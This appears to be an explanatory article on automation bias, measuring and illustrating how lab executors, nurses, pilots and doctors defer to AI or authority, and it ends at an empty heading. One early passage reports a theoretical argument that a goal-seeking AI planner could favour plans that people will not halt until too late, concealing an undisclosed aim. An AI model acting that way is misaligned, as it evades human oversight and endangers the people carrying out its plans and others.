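# Automation bias and deference among scientists who carry out AI-generated experimental plans

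## What deference to an AI planner means and how it is measured

Automation bias is the habit of giving automated output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. Researchers have studied it for decades in aviation and other industries that rely on automatic control. It now matters in laboratories too, because in some of them an AI system designs experiments that people carry out. How much protection those people provide depends on whether they notice instructions that look wrong and speak up about them. It may also depend on whether the AI supplies a *justification*, which is a written statement telling a human reader the reason for an experiment or step.

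An *AI planner* is an AI system that decides which experiment to run or writes the instructions for it. The *executor* is the person who carries out the plan at the bench. The planner is often a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can write plans, protocols and explanations. Typically, someone sets a goal, the planner proposes an experiment with step-by-step instructions, and the executor carries them out and records the results, which the planner uses to propose the next experiment. In LabOS, the subject of Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, an AI also watches the bench through the goggles and guides the wearer during the work. The planner relies on people mainly for physical work. According to an Asia Times article, even a brilliant study plan still depends on skilled people to carry it out, though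 this may not last.

Many people also expect the executor to be a safeguard, an idea older than laboratory planners. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building "tool AI", which would show its results to a person instead of acting on them. His example, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* recounts, was Google Maps, which plots a route but leaves the driving to a person. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a scientific version in which an AI picks out promising drug candidates, and doctors run the trials and decide whether to use the drugs. On this view, a trained person has the chance to catch a bad step before it does harm. The trade magazine GEN reports a similar expectation among scientists today, that even the best AI needs human supervision.

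Regulators and oversight researchers are more doubtful. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned that including a human is unlikely, on its own, to stop a system from producing harmful outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to assign people to oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. Overseers also need enough understanding to notice a problem and enough control to act on it. Executors have plenty of control, since the experiment can't proceed without them. Their understanding is less certain, because they may see a single step without knowing what the experiment is for or which earlier results led to it. They may also have been hired to follow protocols without being asked to judge them.

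### What can be odd about an instruction, and what an executor can do

An *anomalous instruction* is a step that departs from what a competent executor would expect. The term covers both correct and mistaken steps, because the executor usually doesn't know whether a given step is correct. Such a step can have any of four causes.

Something that looks wrong in an AI-generated plan may be a slip, such as a wrong unit, a missing step, or a volume that will not fit the tube, which wastes time and materials. It may be a hazard. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) gives the examples of a mistake in handling a pathogen, which could endanger people outside the laboratory, and incorrect reaction parameters, which could cause an explosion. Or it may be a step that is correct but unfamiliar, such as a setting or an order of work that nobody in the group uses. Such steps are a large part of the reason for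 having an AI planner, so an executor who blocks all of them loses much of its value.

The last possibility is a step that serves an undisclosed aim, either because somebody has misused the planner or because the planner pursues a goal that its users did not intend. The essay *Tools versus agents* gives a reason to worry about the second case. A plan that people will halt once they see where it leads is a poor way of reaching a goal, so a system that searches for effective plans will favour those that people do not want to stop until it is too late. The argument rests on reasoning alone, and it concerns a system far more capable than a protocol writer, one that takes human reactions into account when it ranks its plans. If it holds, the executor in particular would struggle to catch such a plan, since it need not contain a single step that looks odd at the bench.

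These cases can look identical in a written plan. A temperature well above the usual one could be a typing error, a danger or the condition the experiment is meant to test.

The executor can comply, correct the step silently, ask about it or refuse. *Silent correction* means changing an instruction that seems faulty without telling anyone, and it is easy to mistake for good practice. If the step was a slip, the correction saves the experiment, but the planner then receives results from a procedure that differs from the one on record, and the same slip can appear in the next plan. If the step was sound but unfamiliar, the correction replaces the new idea with the old routine, and the group may conclude that the new idea failed. *Questioning* means any visible challenge to an instruction, including asking for a reason, checking a source, refusing or stopping. It helps whether the step is a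 slip, a hazard or an unfamiliar idea. It helps less when the step serves an undisclosed aim and the executor asks only the planner, because the answer then comes from the same source as the step.

### Automation bias as a matter of attention

*Deference* is following an instruction because of its source. It can be reasonable, as when a junior chemist follows an experienced colleague's protocol without rederiving it, or a pilot trusts a well-tested instrument. Automation bias is unreasonable deference to a machine, and it produces two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a machine's wrong instruction or recommendation, for instance by adding ten times too much of a reagent because the protocol lists that amount. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, for instance by overlooking a cloudy sample because goggles like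 those of LabOS showed no warning.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains such mistakes mainly by where people direct their attention, rather than by their thinking too highly of machines. Researchers had until then mostly treated automation bias separately from complacency, the poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that the two overlap. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. It is partly a bias in judgement, but people are also less able to judge a recommendation when they have given little attention to the evidence against it.

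Bench work fits this description well. The scientist has timers running, tubes to label and a sample that must not warm up, and the protocol is the one item that seems to need no effort. They can miss a wrong figure that they would have caught at a desk.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, whether they worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If they are right, telling scientists to stay critical will achieve little, and the other tasks scientists have to do when they reach a bad step matter more. Their review predates LLMs and covers automated and decision-support systems in general, without focusing on laboratories.

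LLMs probably make errors harder to notice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that these models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. A broken gauge may give an absurd reading, but a faulty protocol from an LLM can read like the work of a careful colleague. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so an executor who thinks little of the planner may still follow it, and a questionnaire about trust would not measure that reliance.

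### Counting what people follow and what they question

The simplest measure of deference is the *overreliance rate*, the share of wrong AI outputs that people follow. Someone who ignores all AI output would score zero, even though they also reject correct output. Researchers therefore use the term *appropriate reliance*, which means following correct output and rejecting incorrect output.

Published figures for reliance on AI are not always comparable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found several competing definitions. One formula for overreliance takes the number of correct initial decisions that people change to incorrect ones because of the AI, and divides it by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. It leaves out cases in which someone who would have made the AI's mistake unaided accepts its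 wrong answer. A simpler measure, the share of wrong AI outputs that people follow, includes those cases. The formula also requires an initial answer from the person, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected before showing the AI's advice. Scientists carrying out an AI-generated plan seldom work out their own answer first, so the simpler measure is better for laboratory work. The review also offers little evidence about people who know the task well, because 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers.

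Overreliance rates also don't measure how executors respond to sound steps. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, covers both sound and wrong steps. Here, the signal is a wrong step. Questioning a wrong step is a *hit*, letting it pass is a *miss*, and questioning a sound step is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of wrong steps that the executor questions, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps questioned.

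An executor who questions every step catches all the wrong ones but also flags all the sound ones, so their hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, while both rates are zero for an executor who questions nothing. Neither executor's behaviour shows any ability to tell a wrong step from a sound one, yet a test that scored only hits would give full marks to the one who questions everything. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests of how well people work with AI and use signal detection theory to model the tasks that involve checking.

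The theory separates two things that a raw count of questions runs together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the people who oversee AI. *Sensitivity* is how well they detect errors. *Response bias* is how readily they report one, given the evidence they see. In the usual model, sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

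where z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. An executor who questions 80% of wrong steps and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2.1. One who questions roughly 95% of wrong steps and 30% of sound ones has almost the same d′. The second is no better at spotting errors and simply asks on weaker evidence.

This distinction matters for any attempt to make executors speak up, because a new rule might lead them to ask more questions by helping them spot problems or only by lowering their threshold for asking. The hit rate alone cannot show which. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI recommendation affects how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, whereas tools that help people examine hypotheses leave that threshold about where it would be without AI. An instruction in a protocol presumably affects the threshold at least as much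 as a recommendation does.

Some studies define hits and false alarms differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. A high false-alarm rate there signals overreliance, whereas in the sense used above it signals needless questions. Silent correction is also easy to misclassify because it is neither following nor questioning. A study that records only questions will count it as a miss, while one that looks only at whether the experiment came out right will count it as a success, even though nobody learned that the plan was faulty.

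### When a question is worth asking

How readily an executor should ask depends on how often the planner is wrong and how serious the consequences of a mistake are. The following example and its figures are invented.

Suppose that one step in 100 is wrong, and that 80% of wrong steps and 10% of sound ones look odd to the executor. Carrying out a wrong step wastes 2,400 minutes, or a 40-hour working week. Asking about a step takes ten minutes and always exposes any error.

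Of 1,000 steps, ten are wrong, and eight of those look odd. Of the 990 sound steps, 99 also look odd. The executor therefore meets 107 odd-looking steps, of which eight, or about 7.5%, are wrong. Asking about an odd-looking step takes ten minutes and saves about 180 on average, which is 7.5% of the 2,400 minutes lost to a wrong step. Only two of the 893 ordinary-looking steps are wrong, so asking about one saves about five minutes on average, less than the question takes. An executor who asks about every step loses much less time than one who never asks, but more than one who asks only about the odd-looking steps.

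Now let the planner improve until one step in 10,000 is wrong, and leave everything else alone.

| | One step in 100 wrong | One step in 10,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an odd-looking step is wrong | 7.5% | 0.08% |
| Average saving from asking about it | about 180 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Cost of asking | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The executor is exactly as perceptive as before, but the question has become a waste of time. The general rule is to ask when

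Questioning a step in an AI-generated experimental plan is worthwhile on average when (how many times as likely a wrong step is to look this way as a sound one) > (sound steps per wrong step) × (loss from a needless question ÷ net gain from a needed one).

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same kind of rule, with a separate value for each of four outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm, and correctly leaving a sound step alone. In the example, a wrong step is eight times as likely as a sound one to look odd, and asking about odd steps is worthwhile only if at least about one step in 1,900 is wrong.

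So an executor who lets an odd step pass is not necessarily showing automation bias. If the planner is good enough, staying silent about ordinary errors is reasonable deference, and it becomes more reasonable as planners improve. A single wrong step carried out without protest could be either one, and telling them apart requires knowing how often the planner errs and what the executor could have seen. The arithmetic also applies only if the executor noticed the step and weighed it. Someone who was watching the timer instead made no such calculation, even if silence was the right choice.

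The conclusion reverses when the possible harm is very large. With the same good planner, wrong once in 10,000 steps, a ten-minute question about an odd-looking step is still worthwhile if an error would do harm equivalent to more than about 12,500 minutes of work, a little over five working weeks. A serious fire, a maimed colleague or an escaped pathogen is far worse than that. If the harm exceeds about 450,000 minutes, nearly four working years, even steps that look ordinary are worth checking. In dangerous work, then, the harm a wrong step could do is a better reason to stop and ask than how strange the step looks. But the executor has an incentive not to ask, because each question takes ten minutes of their time, while much of the harm may fall on other people.

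## Experiments on people following orders from machines and superiors

Scientists given an AI-generated plan have to decide whether to follow it, so the most comparable experiments are those in which people had to carry out an order or refuse it. Few of these involve scientists. Most come from hospitals and flight simulators, where a trained person may also be the last one able to catch a mistake.

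### Wrong orders in hospitals

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man calling himself Dr Smith telephone 22 nurses on night duty. None of them had met him or knew that they were in a study. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that he asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten from the medicine cabinet. Astroten was a drug invented for the study, and its label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. It was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone. Dr Smith said that he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug before a hidden observer stopped them. Only one asked who he was and why he was on the ward.

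The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. Of the 21 who complied, about half had not noticed that the dose exceeded the limit printed on the box. The rest had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The well-known 95% compliance figure therefore combines nurses who missed the problem with nurses who deferred to the doctor. A written reason for the dose could have helped the nurses who had noticed the problem, though it might have reassured them instead. It would have helped the others only if it made them look at the dose.

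The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. Hospital staff routinely broke the rule that should have stopped the nurses.

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson tried a version closer to ordinary practice and got almost the opposite result.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor unknown to the nurse | The name of a real doctor whom the nurse knew |
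| Drug | Invented for the study | Valium, which nurses knew well |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Free to consult |
| Nurses who went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The difference is far too large to be chance, even with so few nurses. But Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so nobody can say which of them caused the difference. Using a doctor the nurses knew is the least likely cause, since a familiar name should, if anything, make an order easier to accept. Rank and Jacobson credited the nurses' knowledge of the drug's toxic effects and their freedom to talk to one another.

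Later simulations show that people may follow a wrong order from a superior in the room even when they have relevant knowledge and colleagues beside them. Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017), in *Errors During Resuscitation*, gave 48 hospital teams a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician came in and ordered the wrong treatment. According to Simply Psychology, half the teams followed the order, and they tended to be the ones whose members challenged each other poorly or who faced a more domineering actor. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, had a supervisor order trainee anaesthetists to transfuse blood into a patient who had refused it on religious grounds. Most trainees obeyed, and most failed to question the order even when the researchers had set up a team without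 a hierarchy. This suggests that an informal laboratory culture may not be enough to prevent deference.

Training people specifically to challenge a superior seems to work better than more general preparation. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, taught one group of anaesthesia residents how to challenge a supervisor's decision and gave another group only general teamwork training. The first group did better in a simulated emergency.

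Violato and colleagues (2022) had 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine watch an actor, playing a senior anaesthetist, repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight challenged the actor directly. According to Simply Psychology, students under a higher mental load challenged the actor more often, which the researchers had not expected and which fits poorly with the idea that busy people overlook errors. A likely reason is that the failure happened in front of the students, where it was easier to see than a wrong concentration in a protocol, so they only had to decide whether to say something.

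### False alerts in the cockpit

An executor who refuses an AI-generated plan could anger the head of the laboratory who chose the planner, though not the planner itself. People do not find it easy to overrule a machine, even though it has no rank, so rank does not explain everything in the hospital studies.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials. In one event, the automation reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong (also described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics*, 2000). Pilots shut down the healthy engine. When explaining their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember supporting signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews as evidence, since a scientist who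 reports having checked an AI-generated plan against other information may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

Exact rates are easier to get from students, who can work through a hundred events in an afternoon. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

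Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students could have checked the aid's directives by glancing at another corner of the screen, but they followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong ones, an overreliance rate of about 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. They relied on it anyway, and those who said it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong directives. Their reliance did not match their trust, which Ibrahim and colleagues say can also happen with language models.

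On the other hand, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. The aid was worth having in a game where every event counts the same, despite the errors it caused. The same may not hold in a laboratory where one of those errors could start a fire.

Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" with every directive. Neither the partner nor the prompt made a measurable difference. In training, some students learned that they *could* check the aid's directives, some that they *must*, and some were told to check and also heard a description of commission and omission errors.

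| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the directives | 3.84 |
| You must check the directives | 3.31 |
| You must check, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Only the last group did reliably better than the others, but it still followed more than two in five wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as the other groups. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training does not prevent automation bias, and these figures are compatible with that if "prevent" means eliminate. Following about a third fewer wrong directives is still well worth a short talk, though Skitka measured the reduction within a single session and it may not last.

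Having a partner did not help Skitka's pilots, which seems to contradict Rank and Jacobson, whose nurses had colleagues and refused the order. But Skitka's co-pilots had to solve 75 multiplication problems while watching the instruments, so they were just a second distracted person looking at the same screen. The pilots also had no particular doubt to raise with them, whereas a nurse who asks a colleague whether a dose of Valium is right has already noticed the problem.

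### Steady machines and a lost robot

How a machine's errors are spread over time also affects how well people monitor it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants and switched between the high and low shares every ten minutes for others.

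After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching its misses than people with the changing one. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, people caught nearly every miss with either routine. So complacency appeared only when the routine was constant and people had other tasks to do.

Executors usually have timers and other tasks to watch, and a planner that writes one good protocol after another gives them no reason to turn away from those tasks and check its work. But the simulator presented malfunctions within minutes of each other, whereas an executor might run one or two plans in a day and have all evening to think about them. A 30-minute session cannot show whether monitoring declines in the same way over a month of bench work.

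Changing reliability may keep people alert, but seeing a machine fail does not always stop them from following it. In 2016, a Georgia Tech team led by the roboticist Paul Robinette tested this with a robot and a staged fire. Twenty-six volunteers first followed the robot to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor, an alarm went off, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier, although they could have left by the door they had come in through. In smaller follow-up trials, some people went where the robot pointed even when it pointed to a dark room.

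The participants had volunteered for a robot experiment at a university, so when they saw smoke they may have suspected that the fire was part of it and followed the robot as part of the study. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, preferred another explanation. He told CBS News that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". According to the same report, people in simulations without an emergency were less willing to trust a robot that had made mistakes, a finding that matters more for laboratories. Some people also questioned robots that made obvious errors during the evacuation itself.

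### Whether people submit or sign up

Researchers still disagree about why people obey, a dispute that goes back to Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on punishment and learning. An experimenter in a lab coat told them to give another person a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. In the best-known version, 65% of volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

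Milgram explained obedience as submission to authority. He argued that an obedient person enters an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for the consequences. Hofling's study is often read the same way, and Dr Smith's promise to sign the form is consistent with that reading. But nobody asked the nurses whether they felt responsible, and they said that a doctor's dose must be safe, which is a belief about expertise.

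The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that Milgram's volunteers were closer to willing collaborators than to people obeying orders. Their theory of *engaged followership* holds that people continue because they identify with the experimenter and the scientific goal, and stop when they identify more with the victim. Part of the evidence comes from four scripted phrases that Milgram's experimenter used when volunteers hesitated. In one, he told them that the experiment required them to continue. In the last, the only one that was plainly an order, he told them that they had no other choice. In Jerry Burger's partial replication of the study, published in 2009, nobody who heard that last phrase continued.

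That comparison is unfair because only people who had already balked three times heard the last phrase. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in 2014 by giving different phrases to different people, using an unpleasant task that involved no shocks. Appeals to the science kept people going, and the more a phrase sounded like an order, the sooner they stopped.

Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied recordings of interviews that Milgram's staff held with volunteers straight after the sessions. Obedient volunteers mostly said that they had not believed the other person was really being harmed, or that they were following instructions. Few mentioned the value of the research. This counts against engaged followership, though not decisively, since people are often poor judges of their own motives. Different volunteers may also have obeyed for different reasons, some out of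 engaged followership and others for the reasons given in the interviews.

The accounts make different predictions for a laboratory. If people obey because they submit to authority, an AI planner has power only to the extent that the executor sees it as an authority or believes the boss is behind its plan. A confident postdoc who expects a permanent job should then be fairly safe from undue deference. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the people most at risk include those who care most about the project. An explanation of how a strange step serves the research could then make them less likely to question it, much like Milgram's prompt "The experiment requires that you continue."

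Milgram's volunteers believed that continuing would help the science but hurt the person in the next room. Many scientists who carry out AI-generated plans don't face that conflict. When a protocol contains a mistake, following it harms the science, so someone who identifies with the goal has good reason to speak up. Engaged followership, in which people follow orders because they identify with the goal, is therefore mainly a worry when a step is hazardous, especially to others, or when an apparent mistake might be a clever part of the plan.

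Experiments on obeying robots somewhat resemble Milgram's obedience experiments, with a machine in place of the experimenter. Konrad Maj and colleagues (2025), in Poland, had people do a tedious computer task supervised by either a person or a humanoid robot. Most people obeyed the robot, though somewhat fewer than obeyed the person, and they worked more slowly under the robot. Because the instructions were dull but not wrong, the study measured whether people would put up with a machine's orders and did not test how often they would notice a bad one.

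### How far the helpful conditions hold at a bench

People seem to have been more willing to question an instruction when they knew the material, had a colleague to ask, or could see the failure at the time, but no experiment has cleanly tested any of these conditions.

The evidence is strongest for familiarity as a protection, because nurses behaved so differently when ordered to give Valium and Astroten. Scientists have this protection for the parts of a plan that they have done many times. Someone who has run the same reaction for years will stop if the plan gives a temperature that would ruin it. The protection is weakest in conditions that nobody in the group has tried, which is where a planner is most useful. An executor hired to follow protocols may have little of it for any part of a plan. Even without familiarity, people can often check an instruction against a written limit. Hofling's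 nurses had never heard of Astroten, but the maximum dose was printed on the box, just as limits are given on hazard labels and in instrument manuals in a laboratory. About half of the nurses who complied did not notice it.

Most laboratories have colleagues to consult, at least during the day, but they help only if they know something that the plan does not contain. In Rank and Jacobson's study, any experienced nurse could say from memory what a normal dose of Valium was. A colleague at the next bench can likewise judge whether a volume is absurd, but can only guess why an AI-generated plan uses an unusual sequence of steps, or read the same justification. Scientists would naturally put that question to whoever wrote the protocol, but an AI-generated plan has no human author to ask. Half of the resuscitation teams also followed a wrong order with trained colleagues present, so having colleagues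 nearby helps only if people are ready to contradict each other.

At the bench, smoke, foam or an overflowing tube will stop anyone, but most faulty steps give no visible sign of failure. The sample looks normal, the work continues, and the bad result arrives days later, when it could equally be due to an old reagent, the scientist's own mistake or a false hypothesis. In the robot study, by contrast, the volunteers knew that the robot had got lost.

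## Trials in which professionals received wrong AI advice

The best controlled evidence on how trained people handle wrong AI advice comes from medicine. Researchers can give some doctors advice with a planted error, give others the same advice without the error, and compare how the two groups perform.

### Doctors who had trained in checking AI output

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan, which they describe in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For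 the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

According to the trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), doctors named three plausible diagnoses, gave findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

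| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained an error. If the errors did no harm in the other three, reasoning scores in the flawed cases fell by about twice the average, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost roughly 40 points in each flawed case. This estimate is rough because a doctor who spots one error may start to distrust sound advice too, so some of the loss may have occurred in the other cases.

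The trial can't show that the training failed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, points out that every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done. They might have done much worse. Skitka's students, after all, followed fewer wrong directives once they had heard about the errors people make, though they still followed many. The trial does show that a large problem remains after 20 hours of training. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that cues about the AI's accuracy raised scores.

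Qazi and colleagues did not include a group without AI either, so their trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Other work suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy to well below its level without AI.

### Specialists reading images

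Reading an image leaves less room for argument than diagnosing from a written case, and specialists may do it many times a day. The usual benchmark is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

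The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
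| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column shows sensitivity, d′, calculated from the group averages, with any departure from a suggestion treated as questioning it. The inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of correct suggestions and corrected about 20% of wrong ones, so by this measure they could hardly tell the two apart. The true values of d′ may be somewhat higher, because a radiologist could reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one, which the table counts as a miss.

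The very experienced radiologists departed from correct suggestions about 18% of the time, almost as often as the beginners. So they did better because they were better at spotting errors, not because they distrusted the system more. They still misread more than half of the mammograms that the system had labelled wrongly.

It is uncertain how far these figures apply outside the experiment. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without AI. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than AI systems make in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. A lower error rate would do less harm overall, but it might also make each error harder to catch, because people who rarely see errors have little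 reason to expect one.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers checked whether each answer fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one common genetic test requires. In 38 of 560 assisted readings, or about 7%, someone who had been right alone followed a wrong AI estimate to the wrong side of that threshold. These reversals happened even though the display also gave visual explanations of the AI's estimate.

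The 7% is a share of all assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right, and it leaves out people who would have made the same mistake unaided, so it is not an overreliance rate. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI.

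The AI helped on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when there was no time limit. But at the 25% threshold, where the answer could change what happens to a patient, the AI turned 38 right answers into wrong ones and 29 wrong answers into right ones. A laboratory that tracked only the average quality of its AI-assisted work could miss a similar pattern.

All of these are commission errors. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The drop is large, though the study was small and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. The laboratory equivalent is a protocol that leaves out a necessary precaution.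 Every written step is correct, so the scientist carrying it out has to think of the missing one unprompted.

### Whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI

Doctors might follow wrong advice from a respected colleague as readily as wrong advice from an AI. To find out, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its supposed source.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,339 teachers in Greece received wrong grading advice. Each teacher saw one piece of student work, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved a 2.

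| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too low, the AI label left teachers 0.30 points (22%) further from the fair grade after statistical adjustment. The label made no reliable difference when the grade was too high.

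The teachers didn't need expertise to find the fair grade, because they could count the correct answers on the list, just as Hofling's nurses could read the maximum dose on the box. But several teachers commented that they take illness or family circumstances into account, so part of the gap between their grades and the fair grade may have been deliberate.

Teachers also rated the AI as less able and less fair than the colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this distrust had not made them more vigilant. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh grade makes an AI seem competent, but the teachers gave their ratings after they had graded, so they may have chosen them partly to justify what they had already done. If people do defer more to a strict machine, scientists carrying out an AI's plan would be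 more likely to accept a needless precaution, which is the safer error, than the omission of a necessary one.

The wrong advice itself had a larger effect than the AI label. Teachers stayed well over a point away from the fair grade even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, and the AI label added only a fraction of a point. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) found no reliable difference between hints attributed to an AI and hints attributed to people. Their 295 participants, who were not experts, judged whether faces were real or synthetic. On average, they followed 17.9 of 40 wrong hints when the hints were attributed to an AI and 16.7 when they were attributed to people. Sánchez cites a similar result for physicians, whose accuracy suffered about equally whether the same wrong advice was attributed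 to an "AI" or a "human expert".

Much of what these trials call automation bias is probably the ordinary way people take advice. To tell how much of the problem an AI planner has added, a laboratory needs to compare how often its staff follow faulty AI-generated plans with how often they follow faulty plans written by colleagues.

### How far expertise protects

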